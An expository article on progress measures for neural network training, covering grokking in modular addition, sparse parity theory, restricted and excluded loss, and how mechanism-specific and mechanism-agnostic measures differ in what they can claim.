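# Mechanism-specific and mechanism-agnostic progress measures for neural network training

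## What a progress measure is and what it can claim

A progress measure is a number that researchers compute at intervals while a neural network trains, to detect learning that the loss and accuracy curves don't show. The loss is a penalty for wrong or unconfident answers, which training reduces, and the accuracy is the share of answers the network gets right. Either can stay flat for thousands of steps and then change quickly. Those curves alone don't show whether the network had learned nothing during the flat period or had been gradually developing the mechanism behind the later change.

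Progress measures can be mechanism-specific or mechanism-agnostic. To build a mechanism-specific measure, researchers work out the algorithm that the trained network runs, then look for parts of it in checkpoints from earlier in training. They can compute a mechanism-agnostic measure from the network's weights, activations or outputs without knowing the algorithm. Mechanism-specific measures take a lot of work to build, and each fits only one task. Mechanism-agnostic measures are easier to apply to other tasks, but it is often unclear exactly what they measure.

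### One grokking run

Much of this literature goes back to a small experiment reported in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer (a small version of the design behind today's language models) to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 plus 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The other 70% were held-out data, used only to test the result.

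A network like this is a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. The weights turn an input pair into intermediate numbers, the activations, and then into 113 scores, the logits, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit. Each pass through the training pairs (an epoch) ends in one small update of the weights, and a setting called weight decay also shrinks them all slightly each time. A copy of the weights saved during training is a checkpoint.

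Training accuracy reached 100% early, but accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed low for thousands of epochs. During this plateau, neither curve gave any reason to keep training. Around epoch 10,000 came the transition, when held-out accuracy climbed to nearly 100%. The same thing happened with all five random seeds in the team's plots. Power and colleagues had reported this pattern in 2022. It is called grokking, and it means that the network fits its training data early and generalises only much later.

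Nanda and colleagues then examined how the trained network works. The network places each number on a set of circles, so that adding becomes rotating. It uses five of the 56 possible frequencies, and they call these five the key frequencies. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out an identified algorithm like this one. They checked that they had found the right circuit by using ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the computation to see what depends on it. Deleting any one key frequency from the logits sharply increased the loss. Deleting everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the other components were slightly hurting performance.

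Once the circuit was known, researchers could measure how much of it was already present in earlier checkpoints, using restricted loss, which keeps only the key frequencies, and excluded loss, which removes only those frequencies. The circuit formed between roughly epoch 1,400 and epoch 9,400, while training loss and held-out loss both stayed flat. Held-out loss dropped only afterwards, between about epoch 9,400 and epoch 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

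### How the definition changed hands

Nanda's group took the term from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), which studied a different task, sparse parity. The input is a string of, say, 50 random plus and minus ones, and the label is the product of three of them, but the network isn't told which three. The task is hard because even a guess that gets two of the three positions right has zero correlation with the label. Networks trained on it show a long plateau and then a sudden drop in error, so one might suspect that training is a random search that eventually succeeds by chance.

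Barak and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt this. On small problems, training time grew roughly as a power of the input length, with the exponent set by the number of relevant positions, whereas a blind search through possible weights would take time exponential in the input length. None of a million random trials succeeded near the start. The time to success also depended heavily on the initial weights and rather little on which examples were drawn. They inferred that something accumulates during training and that there must be progress measures, scalar functions of the state of training that are "predictive of the time to successful convergence". One simple example is the largest change in any single weight since training began, max |w_t − w_0|. Their theory gives a reason to track this quantity, since the gradient at the start is already slightly different on the relevant positions.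 The quantity also behaves differently when the network trains on pure noise.

In their work on modular addition, Nanda and colleagues credit Barak's group with the idea of a progress measure but define it differently. Their metrics "precede and are causally linked to the phase transition" and change less abruptly than the loss. This definition adds the causal link and no longer includes predicting *when* the network will succeed.

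Later papers use the term differently. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024) describes progress measures simply as metrics causally related to the loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, ties the term to a mechanism. Under its description, a progress measure varies continuously as the mechanism forms, and researchers typically derive it from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier points in training. Barak's weight-change measure, which predates this description, does not fit it well.

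*Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains the only attempt at a formal definition. It defines a progress measure as any real-valued function f of the parameters and the training step for which some second function maps f to 1 when the phenomenon occurs and 0 otherwise. This definition is precise but very permissive. Held-out accuracy qualifies, since one can put a threshold on it. In a single run, even the step counter qualifies, because once we know that the phenomenon occurred at step 10,000, checking whether the run has passed that step detects it perfectly.

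It seems safer to define a progress measure minimally, as a number computed at training checkpoints that changes more smoothly than accuracy and is *meant* to track hidden learning. Anyone who claims that the measure also changes early, or that it has any causal relevance, then has to demonstrate it.

The causal condition needs care because the structure a progress measure describes may cause the transition, but the measure itself cannot. Ablating that structure gives evidence about its role only at the checkpoint being tested. Barez and colleagues point out that ablating a component of a finished language model shows that the behaviour depends on it in that model, but not that the component's formation caused the behaviour. To show causation, a researcher has to interfere with the formation during training and see whether the transition moves.

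### Sorting measures by the information they require

Sorting progress measures by what a researcher needs to compute them gives finer distinctions than the convenient split between mechanism-specific and mechanism-agnostic. Some measures need only the weights. Others need activations, and therefore some inputs to run through the network. Some also need the correct labels for those inputs. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) uses measures of this kind to quantify how cleanly the network's last layer separates the different answers. More demanding measures require a mathematical description suited to the task, and the most demanding require knowledge of the finished circuit.

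| What the researcher must have | Example | Who used it | When it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Sum of squared weights; largest weight change since the start | Nanda and colleagues; Barak and colleagues | During the run |
| Activations on some inputs | O-information, a statistic of how groups of neurons share information | Clauw and colleagues | During the run |
| Activations and labels | Separability of the answer classes in the last layer | Chou and colleagues | During the run |
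| A basis or ordering suited to the task | Sparsity of the weights in the Fourier basis; average gap between the embeddings of consecutive numbers | Nanda and colleagues; Gu and colleagues | During the run |
| The finished circuit | Restricted and excluded loss | Nanda and colleagues | After the run |

The last column matters because restricted loss depends on the trained network's key frequencies, so we can compute it for epoch 3,000 only after training has finished. We can compute the measures higher in the table during training.

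The boundaries between the rows are blurry, as the sparsity score shows. Nanda and colleagues rewrite two weight matrices as sums of waves (the Fourier basis) and compute a Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, over the sizes of the waves. A high value means that a few waves make up nearly all of each matrix. The formula contains no key frequencies, so taken alone, it is mechanism-agnostic. But the choice of waves relies on the team's earlier finding that the trained network's internals were periodic. On another task, such as composing permutations, someone would first have to find the right basis.

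Gu and colleagues' own measure is a similar in-between case. They call it the main embedding difference, and it is the average distance between the vectors that the network assigns to consecutive numbers:

MED = (1/p) Σ ‖φ(i+1) − φ(i)‖, summed over i from 0 to p − 1,

where p is the modulus, φ(i) is the vector for the number i, and φ(p) counts as φ(0). No circuit appears here either. Still, somebody had to decide that 7 and 8 are neighbours, and that decision is a guess about how the network arranges its numbers. The guess can be wrong. One of the key frequencies in Nanda's network is 52, and at that frequency consecutive numbers lie about 166 degrees apart on their circle, nearly opposite each other. If the measure fell in a network like that one, the likeliest reason would be that all the vectors were shrinking.

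Using labels also blurs the line between mechanism-specific and mechanism-agnostic measures. Chou and colleagues call their measures task-agnostic because the measures group inputs by label and use no other task structure. That is a fair use of the word, though others would say mechanism-agnostic. Anyone who has labels for held-out inputs can already compute held-out accuracy, so a label-based measure on held-out data is useful only if it provides information that accuracy does not, or provides it sooner.

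### Five claims, from weak to strong

Papers in this area often report that a measure "tracks" or "reveals" grokking. These verbs cover at least five different claims, each of which needs different evidence. They can mean that the measure changes with generalisation, separates phases of training, changes before generalisation does, forecasts unseen runs, or identifies what the network is learning and why.

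Plotting a measure under the accuracy curve of one run is almost no evidence that it moves with generalisation, because anything that drifts steadily through training will line up with a single rise. Useful evidence comes from several seeds plus control runs. Modular addition offers two natural controls. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks never grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, and that with enough training data the delay disappears and training and test loss fall together. A good measure should stay flat in the runs that never generalise and move without delay in the runs that generalise at once. How a measure moves with generalisation can also depend on the training recipe. The sum of squared weights falls in Nanda's run, most sharply during the transition, but Chou and colleagues point to work by Kumar and colleagues on modular addition without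 weight decay, in which the size of the weights rises as the network generalises.

Separating phases is a bit more demanding, since any curve can be cut into segments and labelled. Nanda and colleagues divide their run into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. Clauw and colleagues, working with a two-layer network on addition modulo 97, find five phases when weight decay is low: feature learning, emergence, divergence, delayed emergence and decoupling. With higher weight decay, divergence and delayed emergence disappear. Supporting such a division requires a rule for placing the boundaries, written down before looking at new seeds, and some independent reason for the names. "Circuit formation" has such a reason, because there is a circuit and one can measure how much of it exists. Clauw and colleagues infer "feature learning" from low synergy (information that neurons carry only jointly)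 and high redundancy. That interpretation may well be right, but the same measurements would also fit other interpretations.

The claim that a measure moves first is about lead time, the number of steps between the measure's signal and the transition. Identifying either point requires a threshold. Restricted loss starts to fall during circuit formation, well before held-out loss does, but it falls gradually, so the step at which it "moved" depends on the threshold chosen. Chou and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting a proportion. Across their tasks, roughly 5% to 50% of the total improvement in separability on held-out inputs comes before held-out accuracy starts to rise. A proportion of 50% is a real head start, but 5% would be hard to tell from noise during the run. A measure with a lead time in hindsight may also have none in practice. The formula for restricted loss, for example,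 becomes available only when the run is over.

Evidence that progress measures can forecast is thin, which is a rather large gap given that Barak's original definition was about predicting the time to success. Testing a forecast means fixing the measure, threshold and decision rule on one set of runs, applying them to runs that played no part in choosing them, and counting false alarms as well as hits. Clauw and colleagues propose a small early peak in synergy as a candidate signal. They compare four values of weight decay. At 0.1 and 2 the peak appears and the networks grok, while at 10 and 50 synergy stays lower and the networks never grok. They call for more models and statistical tests before anyone relies on the peak, but they do not mention that the weight-decay setting alone separates success from failure in these runs. Because that setting is known before training starts, the peak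 would have to predict the outcome better than the setting does. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the transition will come. Barez and colleagues, reviewing the wider literature in 2026, conclude that nearly all demonstrations of internal change preceding behavioural change are retrospective, and that early-warning signals need prospective validation before they can be considered reliable.

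A progress measure can also be claimed to identify what the network is learning and why. Showing what it learns requires a circuit that holds up under ablation tests, as one does for modular addition. To explain why the network learns it, researchers need to intervene on training. Nanda and colleagues also have some evidence of this kind, since reducing weight decay delays grokking and removing it without adding other regularisation prevents it.

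Mechanism-agnostic measures can sometimes support this last claim too. Chou and colleagues re-examined a reported case of grokking on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in which the network was trained on only 1,000 images with greatly enlarged initial weights. The accuracy curves look like grokking, but the final held-out accuracy is only about 80%, while a support vector machine, a much older method, gets close to 98% on the task. When they fitted a fresh linear classifier to the network's last-layer activations at successive checkpoints, its accuracy fell during the plateau. The network's representation of the digits was therefore getting worse, the opposite of what would happen if a circuit were gradually forming. With ordinary initial weights and more data, the delay went away. These results distinguish two kinds of run that accuracy alone would group together, though they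 don't identify an algorithm.

That example also shows that the five claims are only roughly in order of strength. A measure could forecast well without anyone understanding it, as barometers did for sailors before anyone had a theory of weather fronts. Restricted loss, by contrast, identifies the mechanism developing in the network but doesn't forecast anything.

### Where the researchers stand

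Nanda and colleagues argue for studying mechanisms with an example from language models. As these models grow, their scores on many benchmarks jump, while their cross-entropy loss falls gradually. The loss is already a smooth measure, but it does not explain why the jumps happen, and an account of the circuit can. They also acknowledge the limits of their approach. Their analysis took a great deal of manual effort, and their measures fit small networks on one algorithmic task. They do not oppose the mechanism-agnostic approach, and they write that automated analysis and task-independent measures "seem necessary" for larger models.

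Clauw and colleagues raise three objections to measures built from circuits. Finding circuits depends on human effort, which limits scale and allows subjective bias; the resulting measures are specific to a task; and the approach ignores what emerges from interactions between components. Nanda's group fully concedes the points about effort and task-specificity. Ablation at least partly answers the objection about bias, because removing everything outside the circuit would not normally *improve* the loss if the account of the circuit were wishful thinking. The objection about interactions is the most interesting but, for this circuit, the least convincing. The Fourier account describes how embedding, attention and later layers combine to produce one result, and restricted loss acts on the combined output. The interactions objection is stronger against analyses that score neurons or attention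 heads one at a time.

A progress measure can also have a general formula but have been tested only narrowly. Clauw and colleagues call their approach task-independent, and the O-information formula contains nothing specific to addition. But they tested it on one small architecture and one arithmetic task, after clustering 250 neurons into ten groups to make the computation feasible. They list both the narrow testing and the clustering among their limitations.

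Chou and colleagues largely accept the trade-off. They acknowledge that circuit-based measures are easier to interpret in terms of the learned algorithm, and they call the loss of some interpretability "a natural cost of universality". Oddly, they then criticise other mechanism-agnostic measures on interpretability, arguing that these detect grokking without explaining why generalisation comes late. They prefer to call their own measures "diagnostic" because, in their view, these reflect the network's state as well as its progress.

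Gu and colleagues criticize both kinds of measure. They argue that Fourier-based measures are cumbersome, and that existing measures of every kind show properties of the trained weights without a proof that training had to produce them. They propose that weight decay spreads the embeddings evenly, and that other measures work because they pick up some aspect of that evenness. If so, several apparently different measures would be tracking the same property, and agreement among them would be weaker evidence than it seems. But their proofs concern only arithmetic modulo a prime, so the explanation has narrower support than the criticism.

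Barez and colleagues raise a reservation that applies to all the work discussed here. They note that the standard grokking experiment differs from language model pretraining in dataset size, weight decay strength and the number of passes over the data, and that nobody has yet shown that its quantitative conclusions carry over to pretraining.

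## Building a measure from a known circuit

To measure how much of a mechanism exists partway through training, researchers first have to know which mechanism to look for. They can work it out from theory before training anything, as Barak and colleagues did for sparse parity, or reverse engineer a network that has already learned the task, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition. Theory can explain why hidden progress happens, but only for tasks simple enough to analyse on paper. Reverse engineering doesn't require a theory of training, but it can't begin until a network has learned the task.

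### Sparse parity: theory first

In sparse parity, the label y of a list x of n random signs (+1 or −1) is the product of the signs at k hidden positions, which form the set S:

y = ∏ x_i, taken over the positions i in S.

A nearly correct guess at S is no more accurate than any other wrong guess, but the gradient contains a little information about S. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. The population gradient is the average of the gradient over all possible inputs, so it has none of the noise of a small batch.

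The simplest case in the paper is a single neuron whose weights all start at 1. Its output is the sum of the signs when that sum is positive and 0 otherwise, and the loss is −y times the output. The population gradient for weight i is then

g_i = −E[ y · x_i · M(x) ],

where E means the average over all inputs, and M(x) is 1 when the signs sum to zero or more and 0 otherwise. If position i belongs to S, then x_i occurs twice in y · x_i and cancels, because any sign times itself is 1. That leaves a product of k − 1 signs. If position i does not belong to S, nothing cancels and the product has k + 1 signs. Each entry of the gradient therefore measures how strongly a majority vote over the whole input correlates with a product of either k − 1 or k + 1 of its signs.

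A majority vote correlates more strongly with short products than with long ones. When n is odd and k is even, the entries for the relevant positions are larger than the others by a factor of (n − k)/(k − 1). For 51 inputs with 4 relevant positions, that factor is about 16, with entries of roughly 0.0011 and 0.00007. This difference reveals S before the network has learned anything.

Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. The correlation between a function f and the product of the signs in a set is one of the function's Fourier coefficients, written f̂(set). The function has a γ-Fourier gap at S if

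|f̂(S⁻)| ≥ |f̂(S⁺)| + γ

for every set S⁻ made by deleting one position from S and every set S⁺ made by adding one. Given such a gap, anyone who can estimate every entry of the gradient to within γ/2 can read off S, because its k positions have the k largest entries. The number of examples this takes grows as 1/γ². For the majority vote, γ shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples grows roughly as n^(k−1). In the case with 51 inputs, 1/γ² is a little under a million.

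Their proof for a two-layer network assumes an even k, starting weights of +1 or −1, and batches so large that the relevant positions stand out after a single step. Their experiments succeeded under much looser conditions, even with one example per step. The natural explanation is that the same small bias accumulates over many noisy steps, but they acknowledge their theory doesn't prove this.

### What they tracked during training

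The theory suggested three quantities to track. One is the Fourier gap, recomputed from the current weights. They plotted a slightly relaxed version, the largest gradient entry among the relevant positions minus the largest among the irrelevant ones. They computed it exactly by averaging over all 2^n inputs, which is feasible only for small n. For a single neuron with a sine-wave response, the gap was positive at the start in all ten runs and grew during training. The growth surprised them because their analysis covers the gradient only at the starting weights.

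They also plotted the weights on the relevant positions directly. These weights grew steadily while the loss stayed flat, and the loss moved only once they exceeded all the weights on irrelevant positions.

The third quantity is the largest weight change since the start, max |w_t − w_0|. It is justified by treating each weight as a random walk. Noise moves a weight a distance that grows with the square root of the number of steps, whereas a consistent bias moves it in proportion to the number of steps, so the bias eventually moves it further. Knowledge of the mechanism led to this measure, but the measure is mechanism-agnostic because its formula doesn't contain S, so someone who doesn't know the answer can still compute it.

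The evidence that any of these quantities predicts the time to success is modest. Barak and colleagues require only that a progress measure be statistically dependent on the time remaining, and they point out that trivial measures also meet this condition. They don't try to characterise how the largest weight change evolves during training or use it to forecast the time to success.

### Why the error stays flat

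The exact analysis of the plateau uses an idealised network called a disjoint-PolyNet. This network splits the n inputs into k blocks of n′ = n/k positions, with one relevant position in each block. It takes a weighted sum within each block and multiplies the k sums together. The analysis assumes training by gradient flow, which takes infinitely small steps on the population gradient.

The irrelevant weights never move in this setting. The relevant weight in each block grows at a rate equal to the product of the relevant weights in the other blocks. If they all start at 1, they share a single value v, which obeys

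dv/dt = v^(k−1).

For k = 3 the solution is v = 1/(1 − t). The weight doubles by halfway through training, reaches ten times its initial size at the 90% mark, and goes to infinity at t = 1. The error stays close to 50% until v is large enough to stand out from the combined effect of the irrelevant weights in its block, which is about √n′. By then v is growing so fast that little time remains before t = 1.

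Barak and colleagues prove that the share of training time spent at 49% error or more is at least 1 − O(n′^(1−k/2)). This share approaches 100% as the blocks get longer, but it can be lower at realistic sizes. Solving the equation for k = 3 gives roughly 70% for blocks of 100 positions and 97% for blocks of 10,000, while k = 4 gives about 96% for blocks of 100. In every case, v rises smoothly throughout the period when the error looks stuck.

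### Modular addition: taking the network apart

Nanda and colleagues had no comparable theory to work from, so they reverse-engineered the one-layer transformer they had trained to add modulo 113. The network takes input of the form "a b =" and gives its answer at the equals sign. It represents each number as a 128-value embedding vector. Four attention heads combine information from the two numbers, a hidden layer of 512 neurons processes the result, and a final matrix turns it into 113 logits. They trained the network on 30% of the possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, with a weight decay of 1.

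Their account of the trained network has four steps. For each key frequency k, let w_k = 2πk/113.

1. The embedding converts a and b into cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a), cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k b). These are the coordinates of two points on a circle.
2. The attention heads and hidden layer multiply these values and combine them to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle, w_k(a+b). With α for the first number's angle and β for the second's, the school formulas are cos(α+β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and sin(α+β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.
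3. For each candidate answer c, the final matrix computes cos(w_k(a+b−c)) = cos(w_k(a+b))cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a+b))sin(w_k c).
4. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over the key frequencies.

Every cosine in the sum equals 1 when c is the correct answer, so the correct answer scores highest even with a single frequency, but only by a small margin. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. At frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two cosines separates it clearly from the correct one. The network's key frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights on all five, the correct answer scores 5. The highest-scoring of the 112 wrong answers are off by 16 in either direction and score about 2.6.

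The first evidence for this account came when Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the embedding, which rewrites it as a sum of waves. Only six frequencies were noticeably strong, and later parts of the network used five of them. The matrix from the hidden neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of these five key frequencies, and the remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. For 433 of the 512 hidden neurons, a simple formula in a single frequency explains over 85% of the neuron's variation. Five cosines explain 95% of the variation in the logits.

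These findings show that the network contains the structure, but a network can contain structure it doesn't use. The team therefore edited parts of the trained network and measured the loss again.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)) parts of those formulas | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
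| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten cosine and sine directions in the hidden layer's output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Without its ten directions, the network does worse than if it gave all 113 answers equal probability, which would produce a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73. The improvements in the middle rows are large as percentages but tiny in absolute terms, since the loss was already close to zero. The important result is that removing nearly everything outside the proposed circuit did not increase the loss.

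The four other random seeds gave the same result with different frequencies. Each of these networks used three or four key frequencies. Removing them raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing everything else lowered it to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Such a test should also include a control with randomly chosen frequencies, since deleting any part of a network might do damage. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) includes this control for networks that add modulo 31. It keeps or removes the same number of random input frequencies and averages the results over 20 draws per network.

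### Computing restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned the logit ablation into a progress measure by applying it to every checkpoint instead of only the last. They first run all 12,769 input pairs through the checkpoint, which gives a 113 × 113 grid of logits for each of the 113 possible answers. A two-dimensional Fourier transform then rewrites each grid as a weighted sum of products of a wave in a and a wave in b, such as cos(w_j a)cos(w_k b). There are as many products as input pairs, so the transform loses no information.

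Each key frequency has four products in which both waves have that frequency: cosine times cosine, sine times sine, and the two mixed products. Five frequencies give 20 products. Restricted loss is the usual loss, computed after setting every term except these 20 products and the constant to zero and transforming back to logits. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs only, computed after removing just the key-frequency terms.

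Anyone reimplementing this measure has to choose which terms to keep. The four products at one frequency can be combined into the cosine and sine of w_k(a+b) and the cosine and sine of w_k(a−b), but the algorithm doesn't use the last two. The paper describes 20 terms and says that they correspond to the waves in a + b, but there are only ten such waves. Its earlier ablation of the final network keeps 40 components, perhaps because it also includes the waves in a alone and b alone. Keeping only the ten waves in a + b is the strictest version and the easiest to interpret.

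The team found the key frequencies by applying a Fourier transform to the final network's neuron-to-logit matrix and picking out the frequencies with substantial strength. Each run needs its own analysis because the frequencies differ from seed to seed. A footnote describes an alternative that computes excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and takes the largest value. The resulting curves were broadly similar. This variant can run during training because it doesn't require the finished network's frequencies, though it still depends on knowing that the network will use Fourier waves.

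Restricted and excluded loss do not add up to the ordinary loss, and neither gives the percentage of the circuit that is complete. *Where Grokking Happens* (2026) applied similar tests to 12 addition cases, using a protocol fixed in advance. The restricted version changed in the expected direction in all 12 cases and the excluded version in 11, but the paper warns that such quantities are nonlinear and are not additive shares of performance. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a result by Tian for a two-layer network trained with a modified squared loss, where the total loss does split exactly into one term per frequency. The cross-entropy loss used to train Nanda's network does not split this way because it depends on all the logits at once.

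### The three phases

These curves show what happens in each of the three phases that Nanda and colleagues distinguish.

| Curve | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Stays low |
| Held-out loss | Stays high | Flat and high | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | Stays high | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |

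During memorisation, excluded loss falls along with training loss. The network gets the training pairs right even with the key frequencies removed, so its success must come from something else.

During circuit formation, training loss stays flat but excluded loss rises, which means that the training answers increasingly depend on the key frequencies. The memorised solution must also be weakening well before the phase called cleanup. If it had remained intact while the circuit grew beside it, the network could still answer the training pairs without the key frequencies, and excluded loss would stay low. Restricted loss starts to fall over the same period, as the key frequencies become better able to do the task alone.

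Held-out loss stays high throughout this phase because the remains of the memorised solution still interfere with the answers on new pairs. During cleanup, weight decay removes these remains, and the weight matrices quickly become concentrated on a few frequencies, as measured by the Gini coefficient. The circuit is largely in place by this point, so the sudden rise in held-out accuracy comes mainly from removing the interference.

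The division into phases holds up fairly well in other runs, though the timing varies. All five seeds finish memorising by about epoch 1,400, but they complete the later phases at different times. A control run without weight decay never generalises, and its excluded loss never rises, so the measure doesn't just drift upwards with training time. In a two-layer version of the network, excluded loss also rises fairly smoothly before the network generalises.

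### A lookup table as a check

The following example calculates the values these measures would take for a network that had only memorised its training data. The calculation is original, not from the paper, and uses the strict version of the projection, which keeps only the constant and the ten waves in a + b.

Suppose the network is a pure lookup table. For each of the 30% of pairs in the training set, it assigns a logit of 20 to the correct answer and 0 to every other answer. For held-out pairs, it assigns a logit of 0 to every answer. Its training loss is 112 × e⁻²⁰, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, very close to the loss of the real network at the end of training. Its loss on held-out pairs is 4.73, because it gives every answer equal probability.

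For a single answer, say 7, there are 113 pairs with that sum, and about 34 of them are in the training set. The lookup table gives those 34 pairs a logit of 20 for the answer 7 and the remaining 79 a logit of 0. But a wave in a + b has the same value for all 113 pairs, because they all have the same sum. The projection therefore replaces all 113 logits with their average, 20 × 0.3 = 6, whether or not the pair is in the training set.

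This leaves a spike of height 6 at one sum and 0 at the other 112. Such a spike contains all 56 frequencies in equal strength. Keeping only five of them shrinks its peak to

6 × (2 × 5)/113 ≈ 0.53.

The constant term adds about 0.05 to every logit, which has no effect on the loss. With the correct answer's logit at 0.53 and the others scattered around zero, restricted loss is about 4.2, only slightly lower than the 4.73 of a uniform guess.

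Excluded loss hardly changes. Removing the key frequencies lowers the correct logit on a training pair from 20 to about 19.5 and raises the loss from 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ to about 4 × 10⁻⁷, which is still close to zero. Together, the two measures correctly indicate that the network has memorised its training pairs and has no Fourier circuit.

Restricted *accuracy*, however, is nearly perfect. The correct answer has a logit of 0.53, and with the main run's five frequencies the best wrong answer reaches only about 0.28. If the training pairs were spread evenly over the sums, the correct answer would therefore have the highest logit on every pair, including pairs outside the training set, and restricted accuracy would be exactly 100%. With a random training set, some sums have fewer training pairs than others, and accuracy falls to around 99%.

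This generalisation came entirely from the projection, which averages over all pairs with the same sum and so supplies the fact the network had failed to learn. Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, so it is enough for the correct logit to be slightly higher than the rest. The loss also depends on the size of that margin. Reaching the trained network's restricted loss of 7 × 10⁻⁸ takes a margin of about 21, which is about 40 times the lookup table's.

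Nanda and colleagues plot restricted accuracy in an appendix and take its early rise as a sign that the network has learned to generalise before it removes the noise. Their other curves support this conclusion, but the accuracy curve alone would not, since memorisation could produce a similar rise. The example also suggests ignoring a drop of around half a unit in restricted loss, because a lookup table can produce a drop that large without any circuit.

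Restricted loss isn't foolproof either, since a lookup table with logits of 800 instead of 20 would have a restricted loss close to zero. Weight decay makes such large logits unlikely, but excluded loss is a better safeguard. It would also stay near zero for this table, whereas it would be high for a network that depends on the Fourier circuit, because removing the key frequencies ruins that network's answers.

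### What the measures show, and two limits

Together, restricted and excluded loss show which algorithm a network relies on and when it starts to do so. In the main run, the network's answers on the training data come to depend on the Fourier circuit over about 8,000 epochs, while the ordinary loss and accuracy curves barely change. This is strong evidence that the network doesn't suddenly find the solution when its held-out accuracy jumps. Both measures depend on identifying the right algorithm, since a network that solved the task another way could score badly on both while making steady progress.

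Nanda and colleagues acknowledge manual effort as a limitation, but most of that effort goes into the first discovery. Finding the key frequencies of a new run takes one Fourier transform, whereas discovering that the network used frequencies at all meant examining the embedding, attention heads, neurons and output matrix by hand.

They also acknowledge that the measures don't predict when the transition will happen. They identify no value of restricted or excluded loss at which the transition must follow, and they call the missing piece "a general notion of criticality". Without it, someone watching excluded loss rise at epoch 5,000 could tell that a circuit was forming, but not whether held-out accuracy would jump in 1,000 epochs or 10,000.

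## Checking that the network learned the circuit being measured

If a network solves its task without the circuit that a mechanism-specific measure tracks, the measure can stay flat throughout training, just as it would for a network that never learns the task.

This can happen even when two networks run the same algorithm. The following calculation does not come from any of the papers. Suppose one modular-addition network uses the five key frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in their main network, and a second network, trained from different starting weights, uses five other frequencies. If someone computes restricted loss for the second network using the first network's frequencies, this removes everything the second network has computed, because waves of different frequencies have zero correlation. All 113 answers then get the same logit, and restricted loss stays at ln 113 ≈ 4.73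 even though the network answers every held-out pair correctly.

Excluded loss doesn't reveal the mistake, because removing frequencies that the network doesn't use leaves its training loss close to zero. The two measures together would therefore wrongly suggest pure memorisation.

If each run drew its five frequencies uniformly from the 56 available, two runs would share none of them about 61% of the time:

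(51 × 50 × 49 × 48 × 47) / (56 × 55 × 54 × 53 × 52) ≈ 0.61.

They would share exactly one about 33% of the time, and that case might be more misleading. Suppose each wave in the logits has a height of 7, roughly what a final loss near 10⁻⁷ requires. Keeping one of the five waves gives a restricted loss of about 2.9, which a reader could easily mistake for a sign of a half-built circuit.

Researchers therefore have to refit the measure to each finished run, which is why it is retrospective.

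### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can also use the same waves in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and found two main algorithms. Both place the numbers on circles. The clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues described, adds the two numbers' angles. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the direction of that line gives the answer. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) notes that adding angles requires products of the two embeddings, whereas the pizza's vector addition is linear. After that addition, the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary hidden neurons can easily compute.

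For one frequency, the logits for a candidate answer c are

clock: cos(w_k(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a+b−c)).

The extra factor is the distance from the midpoint to the centre. It approaches zero when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, so a single pizza circle handles those pairs badly. Networks compensate by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while a clock network with three circles got every sum right.

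They use two metrics to tell the algorithms apart:

- **Gradient symmetricity** compares how the logits respond to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. It is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients. The pizza algorithm adds the embeddings and so treats them alike, which gives a value near 1.
- **Distance irrelevance** takes the correct answer's logit for every pair. It divides the average spread among pairs with the same a − b by the spread among all pairs. In a pizza network, a − b largely determines this logit, so the value is low.

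A typical pizza network scored 0.99 on symmetricity and 0.17 on distance irrelevance, while a typical clock network scored 0.33 and 0.85. Zhong and colleagues put the boundary between the two types at a distance irrelevance of about 0.4.

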